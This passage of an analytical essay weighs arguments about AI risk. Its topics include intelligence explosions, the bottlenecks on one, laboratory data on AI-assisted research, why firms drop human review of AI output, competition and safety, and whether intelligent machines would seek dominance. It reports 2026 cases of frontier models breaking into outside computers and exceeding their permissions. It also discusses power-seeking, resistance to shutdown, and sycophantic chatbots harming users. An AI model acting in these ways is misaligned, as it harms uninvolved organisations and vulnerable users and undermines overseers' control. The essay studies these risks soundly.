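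Thorstad can reply that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But the linearity depends on the scale, and chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent.

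The loop also doesn't require AI researchers to become twice as intelligent. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers of the same ability. Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles their output, though, which makes r smaller.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process can also limit its overall speed. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster. Thorstad argues that a fast and sustained intelligence explosion would have to overcome every major bottleneck of this kind.

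The most likely bottleneck in AI research is experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A million extra AI researchers would not help much if they all had to share the same chips.

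Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that experiments need a lot of computing power and that training a new model takes months, but they think researchers could work around both problems. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers might waste fewer of them. Nobody knows how far this would go. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing power, but their results were inconclusive. These bottlenecks are Thorstad's best objection to a long explosion, but they don't rule out a short one. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of research into a year.

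His third objection is that chips face physical limits. Those limits matter for a loop that depends on building better chips, but Davidson and Houlden assume no new chips.

Magnus Vinding writes in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that most of our machines and energy-harvesting technology already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 15% can double its efficiency fewer than three times, and one at 40% only once. This is a good reason not to expect huge improvements in engines or solar panels, but it is weak evidence about computing, because even conventional chips probably have room for about a 200-fold improvement.

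Vinding's broader point is harder to answer. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he says, our cars would be no faster and we would have no more energy. A machine could become much better at thinking without becoming much more powerful, at least until someone built it new equipment. An intelligence explosion would therefore not guarantee that a machine could defeat us. It would matter most for tasks limited mainly by thinking, such as writing software or breaking into computers.

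In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that such feedback loops are not new. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes Intel as a superintelligence that improves itself. Its engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers they use for the next design. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger. The best reply is that this loop was only partial, because faster chips helped the engineers but could not replace them, so the supply of engineers still limited the work. An AI system that could do the whole job would remove that limit. Vinding plausibly expects hardware and energy to become the next bottlenecks, but the software might improve a great deal first.

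### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Nearly all of these are self-reported, and the companies have an interest in making their products look useful.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread widely after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent. Anthropic also said that code output per person had risen eightfold. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, since AI systems may just write longer programs.

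Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This test bears more directly on self-improvement, because choosing what to try next is one of the skills that researchers most doubt AI has, although Anthropic was still testing its own product.

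OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use coding agents. The company says the share of its research computing power devoted to running them grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

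Estimates of the speed-up vary. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported. A 2025 METR study that measured experienced programmers at work found that AI slowed them down, though the tools have improved a lot since.

METR has also tested whether AI agents working alone could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it resembles the pattern in Thorstad's pond analogy.

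### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

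The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, from the past relation between training computation and index scores. The second factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

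They estimate the actual figure from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that gap, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold gain, which Anthropic reported about itself, is very likely too high. The gains in METR's survey would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

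They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is growing. This is a reasonable reading of poor data, but the 9% average includes an early period when AI gave researchers little measurable help. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates collected in the paper differ. Anson Ho and others found in 2024 that the efficiency of the main stage of training triples each year. Whitfill and others put the annual gain for the whole development process at 3.5 times, and Ho put it at ten times in 2026. Hans Gundlach and others found much slower progress in the main stage of training, especially for small models. After three years, algorithms would be 27 times as efficient if efficiency tripled annually, and 1,000 times as efficient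 at Ho's later rate. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate, keeping the other assumptions the same.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and others, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
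| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's estimate from 2026, the threshold falls below 9%, so the feedback would already be strong enough. I put little weight on that row because, since coding agents arrived, research effort has probably also grown faster than the assumed threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. But changing the estimate alone can reverse the conclusion.

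Gundlach's work also raises the possibility that new algorithms help mainly when developers train ever larger models, in which case progress could stall once the supply of chips stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. If the supply were fixed, they might look for different ones.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become superb at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at judging people or running a business. Such an explosion in some abilities would not produce the superintelligence that Good had in mind.

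We may not notice at once if the feedback becomes strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. A system can cross the threshold before progress visibly accelerates, just as a disease can be spreading out of control while cases are still few. More money and chips can also produce rapid progress while the number is still below 1. Two of the economists behind the September paper wrote in METR's note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

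### Many fast copies

A human-level system may pose a threat even without an intelligence explosion. Once developers have trained one, they can copy it, and they already own the hardware to run the copies. Suppose training lasts 100 days and takes 10²⁸ operations, the figure that Davidson and Houlden use for a system able to automate AI research. The hardware must then perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. If running one copy takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's preferred estimate for the brain, the same hardware can run more than a million copies at once.

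The copies could also be fast. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person and so doing a year's thinking in 12 days. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 systems, which together would do as much thinking as 900,000 people. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

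Vinding uses Naam's comparison with Intel to make self-improvement look ordinary, but the comparison also supports this argument. If a large company is already a kind of superintelligence, then a million cooperating copies of a human-level system would be one too, even if no copy were smarter than a good engineer. Unlike Intel, an organisation made of copies would not depend on thousands of people who can refuse to take part.

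A million copies would share the same blind spots, which would make them less useful in some ways than a million different people, and they would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and human replies. Thorstad adds that anyone who argues for an existential threat without assuming an intelligence explosion has more to prove. Slower progress gives rival projects time to catch up and everyone else time to react, and the person making the argument has to explain in detail how weaker machines could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. That explanation is easier to write if the machines could do the work of a million tireless experts, but it is still needed.

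The number of copies also depends on how much computing each one needs. If each needs 10²¹ operations per second, the hardware in the example could run only one. The developers would then have a single human-level worker, and the danger would depend on how quickly anyone, including the machine, could make its software more efficient.

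## Whether companies would build a general, human-like system

A system that could do the work of a million experts is no threat if nobody builds it, or if its owners never let it act. Some critics expect the market to keep companies from building such a system or letting it act. They argue that customers pay to have tasks done, so a company that tried to sell them an artificial person would lose business to companies with better tools.

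### The case for specialised machines

The modern economy depends on specialisation. Machines took over arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting, and each machine was useless outside its own job. If this pattern continues, general intelligence looks like a poor product, because in every market a general machine would compete with a specialised one whose makers had spent their whole budget on that job.

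Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the most careful version of this argument. He starts from the services buyers want, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. None of these needs every skill a machine could have. The economy does need a way to produce new services on request, and AI systems that do AI research could provide it. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. A development system builds a translator or a spacecraft designer, for example, and people test the new system before it starts on its task. The translator doesn't have to pursue goals in the wider world. It doesn't have to improve itself either, because the development system does that.

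Drexler therefore accepts that AI will become general. His term "comprehensive" covers everything that "general" covers in AGI. But he rejects the idea that all this ability has to sit inside one agent with its own goals. If the ability is spread over many systems, engineers can test each component separately and use one system to look for faults in another's work. A single agent would make this harder and give customers nothing extra, so he concludes that such agents "offer no compelling value".

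Human-like motives look even less attractive to a buyer. A firm that automates its accounts wants them to be correct and on time. Ambition or boredom would make the software harder to manage.

### What the market bought

The prediction that specialised machines would outcompete general ones has failed for most language tasks. Companies now train one large model and sell it for translation, programming, summarising documents and answering medical questions.

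The reason is mostly cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a general model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each task costs $100,000, while building a specialised system from scratch costs $5 million. Specialised systems are cheaper for up to 204 tasks, and the general model is cheaper beyond that. The general model can also take on thousands of small tasks that nobody would have spent $5 million to automate. Broad knowledge helps with single tasks too. Drexler himself noted that a translator works better if it knows a lot about the world.

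Specialised machines are still used. A calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more cheaply than any language model, but a general model can pass the calculation to one. The market has ended up with general systems that use specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

Investors have put huge sums into general models. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Share prices only reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong, but the money raised still funds the attempt to build a general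 system.

The laboratories also say that they want general agents. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The proposal implies that they think somebody might build one.

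Drexler himself expected scientific curiosity and an old ambition to draw people towards AGI whatever its commercial value, and thought that somebody would probably build it unless others actively prevented them. The AI services he proposed would make this easier, because anyone who can order a new AI system can order a dangerous one. He also thought that agents pursuing an open-ended goal, such as making money, would be particularly hard to deal with. Such agents would appeal to companies because an owner could tell one to earn as much as possible without needing to know which services to order.

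Only the critique's point about motives holds up. Most customers want a system's ability without human-like motives, although some people bought The Sims partly because its characters get lonely. A general system that craved status would probably sell worse than one that didn't, so companies have little reason to build in human-like motives on purpose. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a customer who wants a month-long project finished is still paying for a system that keeps pursuing a goal.

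### The Turing Trap

The economic critique also assumes that companies build whatever is most valuable. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson argues that they often don't. He uses "human-like AI" for machines that can replace people at tasks people already do, so the term refers to the machines' abilities, not their motives. He contrasts automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, with augmentation, in which it lets a person do something new.

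He agrees with Drexler that copying people is usually the less valuable choice. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist then, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

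Companies still build machines that imitate people, for understandable reasons. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers can put a machine into an existing process and compare the costs without redesigning the business. Wages are also the largest item in almost every company's budget. Prices don't correct this bias toward imitation, because a firm that replaces a worker does not pay for the effects on the worker's family and town. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap because replaced workers also lose the bargaining power they would need to change the outcome.

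Automating a whole job is harder than automating one task. Brynjolfsson points out that a machine that reads mammograms leaves 26 other parts of a radiologist's job undone. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do everything. Those assessments are older than today's general models, so they are weak evidence of what is possible now, but they help explain why firms have automated task by task.

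*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested. The criticism is fair, since a tool that lets one lawyer do the work of ten augments her and replaces the other nine. The paper also objects to blaming Turing, arguing that the economic incentives to automate are deeply embedded in modern societies. If that is right, it strengthens the case that companies will build general, human-like systems, because the incentives would remain even if researchers stopped admiring machines that imitate people.

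### Why firms stop checking

The second step also requires somebody to let the system act. Drexler expects people to keep the important decisions. He accepts that machines will control missile defences and fast financial trading, where people are too slow. But strategic decisions usually leave people time to think, and a system that can make an excellent decision can offer them several excellent options instead. Senior people also tend to hold on to their authority.

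This is persuasive for a small number of large decisions, such as a country's nuclear strategy. It is less persuasive once people can no longer tell which option is best, because their choice then adds little but delay. Chess has already reached that point. For some years after Deep Blue, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the best programs now gain very little from human help. Most business decisions are also small and numerous, and a firm has to pay someone to review each one.

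Suppose that an AI system does a task for $2 and a person charges $20 to review the result. Assume that the reviewer catches every failure. A reviewed task then costs $22. An unreviewed task costs $2 plus the expected loss from failures, which is the probability of a failure, p, times the loss from each failure, L. Dropping the review pays if

p × L < $20

If the system fails in 1% of tasks, the firm saves money by dropping review unless each failure costs it more than $2,000. If a better model fails in 0.1% of tasks, the threshold rises to $20,000. As systems become more reliable, firms have reason to stop checking them on tasks where failures are more costly.

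A firm could compromise by reviewing one task in 20, which costs an average of $1 per task. Over thousands of tasks, this gives a good estimate of how often the system fails. But it lets 95% of the failures through, so it offers little protection against a rare disaster.

The sum also leaves out harm to others. If a failure costs the firm $1,500 and other people $10,000, the expected loss at a 1% failure rate is $115 per task, which easily justifies a $20 review. But only $15 of that loss falls on the firm, so it drops the review. The firm would keep the review if the law made it pay for all the damage.

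Liability no longer gives a firm enough reason to be careful when the damage could be greater than the firm can pay. Suppose that one unreviewed task in 100 million does $1 trillion of damage, an expected $10,000 per task. A firm worth $1 billion cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $10 per task, and it still saves money by dropping a $20 review. Human extinction is the extreme case, since the firm would pay nothing if nobody were left to sue.

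In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) formally model the same problem. Automation gets cheaper as computing does, but the cost of checking its output depends on human time. They note that people could check the output of the first popular AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. As systems take on longer tasks, the gap widens between what machines can do and what people can afford to check. Using unchecked systems then becomes "privately rational", while much of the risk falls on others.

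Having one AI system check another is cheaper, but Catalini and his co-authors warn that the two may share blind spots. Automating junior work also removes the training that produces expert reviewers. These arguments are theoretical and do not establish how large the effect will be. Better monitoring tools would have the opposite effect. In the example, a tool that cut the cost of review to $2 would make checking worthwhile for any failure costing more than $200.

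### Whether competition rewards safety

Companies also have reasons to be careful. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give two examples of dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive markets. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident, because frightened passengers go elsewhere. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive.

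Competition worked this way here because customers wanted safety, regulators were strict and courts made companies pay for accidents. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it always does, and they name two ways AI is different. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system has too many uses for anyone to list everything that might go wrong. Engineers also understand how reactors and aircraft work, but can't explain much of what happens inside a trained model.

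The two cases also differ in who gets hurt. Airline passengers choose the airline and are on the plane if it crashes. Leaded petrol is a better comparison for harm to outsiders. Drivers got smoother engines while everyone nearby breathed the lead, and the fuel stayed on sale for decades until governments banned it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to make AI more dangerous. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicts that companies and governments will try to beat their rivals by adopting the most effective agents available, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and seek power. His argument for this is evolutionary, but the simpler claim that competition makes companies less cautious can be tested separately against what they did in 2026.

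Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its case about four months after it happened, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In at least three of the four cases, the models were being tested. Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but they have no say in how a company tests its models, and the organisations the models broke into had not agreed to take part.

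On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. This fits the aviation comparison fairly well, because few customers would want an agent that exceeds its permissions.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was using the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, and had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer.

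The pause is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, which predicts that no leading company will slow down alone. It was also a real sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. However, UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time.

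The claim that competition rewards safety is no stronger. Amodei called the delays costly, and he wants legislation because he thinks nothing else will make every company comply. If customers and investors rewarded caution enough, he would not need to ask for it. His proposals would also restrict Anthropic, which counts against the cynical explanation that large companies like rules smaller rivals struggle to afford. The proposals include assessing the risks of models that a company uses only internally, where customers have the least influence.

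Anthropic's new rules also fall short of its chief executive's advice. To slow recursive self-improvement, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. That is its own interpretation, but it is hard to think of a safety reason for waiting less than a quarter of the recommended time. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

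None of these companies has given up the goal. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January, or later if not satisfied with its progress on security. The delays of 2026 are therefore better evidence about when companies will build more general systems than about whether they will.

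## Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Nick Bostrom explains the danger of superintelligence by comparing humans to gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but he writes that their fate now depends "more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that ours would depend on superintelligent machines in the same way (quoted in the University of York's description of his book). The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) says more bluntly that the gorillas' survival depends on our goodwill.

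The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024), who calls this the gorilla problem, adds that the human and gorilla lineages separated only about ten million years ago and still share almost 98% of their genes. A fairly small biological difference therefore led to an enormous difference in power. Humans didn't have to be better at everything to gain that power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, and that this has not protected them.

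The comparison between humans and gorillas supports the claim that ability brings power, though not necessarily quickly. For nearly all of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people did not threaten gorillas' survival. The power came from tools, numbers and knowledge passed down through generations, and a lone, unarmed person would still lose a fight with a gorilla.

The comparison with gorillas leaves open what would motivate a machine. People have harmed gorillas mostly by clearing forest for farms and mines and by hunting them for meat, and hardly ever from a wish to dominate them. Other people protect gorillas, and as a result the number of mountain gorillas has grown to more than 1,000. The same advantage in ability has led to both harm and protection. Gorillas also had no influence over what humans would want, whereas we design the machines. Bostrom considers this chance to make the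 first move our one advantage, but its value depends on where a machine's motives come from.

### The argument from natural selection

Some psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers think that people who fear an AI takeover are confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, which happened to evolve alongside it in humans.

1. The drive to dominate, aggression and the fear of death are adaptations. They are complex traits in their own right and not by-products of intelligence.
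2. They evolved because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems have no such evolutionary history.
4. Therefore AI systems will lack these motives, unless someone builds them in.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker argued in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. He attributes history's despots to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He also finds it telling that so few prophets of technology imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

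The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case at greater length in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Natural selection tied intelligence to survival in animals, but the two are separate in AI, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. Zador and LeCun still see dangers in AI, which they expect to transform warfare and put many people out of work, but they expect the machines to remain under human command.

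The psychologist Edward Clint, in Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), focuses mostly on the first premise. He argues that aggression depends on sophisticated mental machinery that takes evolution thousands or millions of years to shape and lasts only while it is useful. Such machinery would not appear by accident in a computer, so the most powerful AI imaginable could have "the ambitions of a three-toed sloth".

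The argument that AI lacks evolved drives is well known, but people make it less often than one might expect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The argument about evolved drives appears in only six chains of reasoning, from five speakers. Ten speakers argued instead that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, and eight that the real danger is human misuse. On the other side, 12 speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people.

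Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196 of them, so the counts are probably about right for this podcast, though its guests are not a random sample of experts.

### Elephants, orangutans and pandas

Zador and LeCun support the first premise with examples from two of the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the paper says that females do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight, because winners get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

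Female African savanna elephants seem to be about as intelligent as their Asian relatives, but they have hierarchies, based largely on age, in which older females lead. Intelligence can't explain a difference between two equally intelligent species, so the elephant example supports Zador and LeCun's main point. However, it counts against their remark about testosterone, because all of these animals are female. Spotted hyenas are also hard to reconcile with that remark, since females outrank males even though adult males usually have more testosterone.

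Orangutans are a weaker example because they live alone and have few others to dominate, whatever their motives. The females are not always peaceful either. Fieldworkers in Borneo have seen one female, helped by a male, fatally injure another.

Clint gives pandas, sloths and baleen whales as examples of animals that are far cleverer than a wasp or a centipede and apparently much less ferocious. But male pandas fight over females, and so do male humpbacks, which are baleen whales. Wasps support his argument more than he realises, because paper wasps form dominance hierarchies with brains of under a million neurons, so the drive to dominate needs hardly any intelligence. Clint also mentions dogs, which people bred to be tamer and, in some ways, smarter. But people bred other dogs to guard and to fight, so dogs show only that breeding can increase or decrease aggression.

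Intelligence and social competition are linked among primates. Zador and LeCun accept that intelligence was key to dominance among our ancestors. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites the hypothesis that primate brains grew mainly to cope with complex social lives, which fits the finding that species with a larger neocortex live in larger groups. The elephants and wasps are good evidence that intelligence and a drive to dominate are separable, though the link in primates may be why they seem inseparable to us.

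Animals can show that an intelligent creature need not seek dominance. But they all have an evolutionary history, so we can't infer from them what a mind without one would want.

### The missing premise

The conclusion about AI doesn't follow from the three premises unless natural selection and deliberate design are the only possible sources of such motives. If the argument worked without that assumption, the same reasoning would prove that AI can't use language. Pinker has long argued that the human capacity for language is an adaptation, and AI systems did not evolve it. They learned language anyway, in months, because their training data consisted of it. Clint's estimate of thousands or millions of years applies to evolution, and training can produce a complex trait much faster.

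A drive to dominate could have at least three other sources. A system might seek power or resist being switched off because doing so would help it achieve some other goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Competition among AI systems might favour those that protect and spread themselves. Models trained on human writing might imitate human ambition. Each possibility needs its own evidence, but a critic must rule out all three to keep the conclusion.

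A podcast guest in Koçak and colleagues' data started from nearly the same premises as the critics but reached the opposite conclusion. The guest argued that evolved minds are only a small part of all the minds that could exist, so whether an AI tries to preserve itself depends on how people design it. That would make self-preservation a risk of bad design, which is compatible with the critics' premises because people can build in a motive without meaning to.

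The critique succeeds against the cruder assumption that any sufficiently intelligent machine will automatically want to rule. Anyone who predicts that a machine will seek power has to explain where the motive comes from.

### Systems selected to please

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the most developed recent version of the critique, Heylighen (2026) tries to close this gap by asking what AI systems are selected for. The argument starts from the fact that a living thing must keep itself going by taking in food, repairing its parts and getting rid of waste, or it dies. Evolution has given animals internal signals that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Competition for scarce food and mates added the drive to dominate rivals.

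A language model has nothing like this. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. Data centre staff keep it running, and their work plays no part in the model's decisions.

Heylighen accepts that a kind of selection acts on AI, but he thinks it favours usefulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they liked. He argues that this makes systems submissive rather than dominant. The danger he sees is flattery. Some chatbots have agreed with paranoid or suicidal users until the users came to serious harm.

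This describes chatbots well but fits other systems less well. A company that trains an agent to complete month-long projects rewards it for completing them, and pleasing people is only part of the job. Training also acts on what a system does and cannot directly select its reasons for doing it. A courtier who wants the king's power may flatter him just as a loyal one would, until he has a chance to take it.

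Heylighen's second argument is that a highly intelligent system couldn't be devoted to a single goal such as making paperclips. An agent that judged every possible action by one goal would have too many possibilities to consider. For example, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers. People and language models avoid this problem because many learned values direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen thinks that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

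Heylighen's own example of chess suggests that his argument is too broad. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider. Deep Blue could not have examined them all, so it used rules of thumb to decide which positions were promising, and it beat Kasparov with winning as its only goal. Evidently a system can combine a narrow goal with good shortcuts, at least in a game. The real world is much less tidy, so Heylighen may well be right that a crude maximiser would be incompetent there. Even so, a competent system would not necessarily share our values.

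### Why people might fear AI anyway

If machines have no motive to dominate us, the critics need to explain why so many people expect them to. Clint traces this expectation to prehistory, when there were no courts or police and strangers were a serious danger. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who became wary at small signs of strangers, such as tracks or an abandoned camp. Signs of more capable strangers caused more alarm, so a sophisticated weapon was more frightening than a fishing pole. Clint suggests that a powerful AI sets off the same reaction because it is a capable and unfamiliar mind.

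He offers aliens and ghosts as evidence. People imagine aliens crossing the galaxy to plunder Earth, as if every intelligent species must want what human conquerors want. In ghost stories, death turns ordinary people into remorseless killers, although ghosts have no apparent needs and nobody can injure them.

Evolution could favour too much fear because caution was usually cheap. Suppose that running away costs one unit of effort and ignoring a real enemy costs 1,000. If p is the probability that an enemy is there, running away pays when

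p × 1,000 > 1

that is, when p is greater than one in a thousand. At a probability of one in 500, people who always run will be wrong 499 times out of 500 and still do better than those who stay. Heylighen uses the same reasoning to explain why people see intentions behind thunderstorms.

People seem to trust unfamiliar minds too readily as well as fear them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Many users credited it with understanding and empathy, and some asked to talk to it in private.

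Pinker sees the fear of robots as part of a wider pessimism. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he complains that when pessimists have to admit that life is getting better, they compare humanity to a man falling off a roof who says "So far so good" as he passes each floor. This is a fair complaint about people who predict disaster whatever happens. But a good record is weak evidence about a danger that has not existed before, just as passing each floor unharmed doesn't show that the man will survive the fall.

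Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. Clint mentions the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where visitors' palms sweat although they are safe. At an unfenced part of the rim, the same fear would be reasonable. Both fears have the same evolutionary origin, so we can't use it to tell which one is justified. Whether fear on the walkway is justified depends on how much weight the glass can hold.

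The explanation gives people a reason to distrust their gut feelings about AI, and perhaps the films that exploit those feelings, but it doesn't rebut a reasoned argument that AI is dangerous. Russell makes a similar objection to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had blamed the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk on fear of the unknown. Russell calls this an ad hominem argument, one that attacks the people who hold a view instead of the view itself. He adds that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who knew a great deal about computers, were also worried. Russell then does something similar to Etzioni by suggesting that AI researchers deny the danger out of tribal loyalty. He may be right about their motives, but neither their loyalty nor Hawking's fear is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

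Weighing the possible loss against its probability can even support the people Clint criticises, because a small chance of human extinction may justify considerable expense. The critics' best answer is that caution about AI no longer has only minor downsides. Etzioni, for example, thinks that AI could prevent medical errors and car accidents. If he is right, delaying it would lead to more deaths.

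### Danger without a wish to dominate

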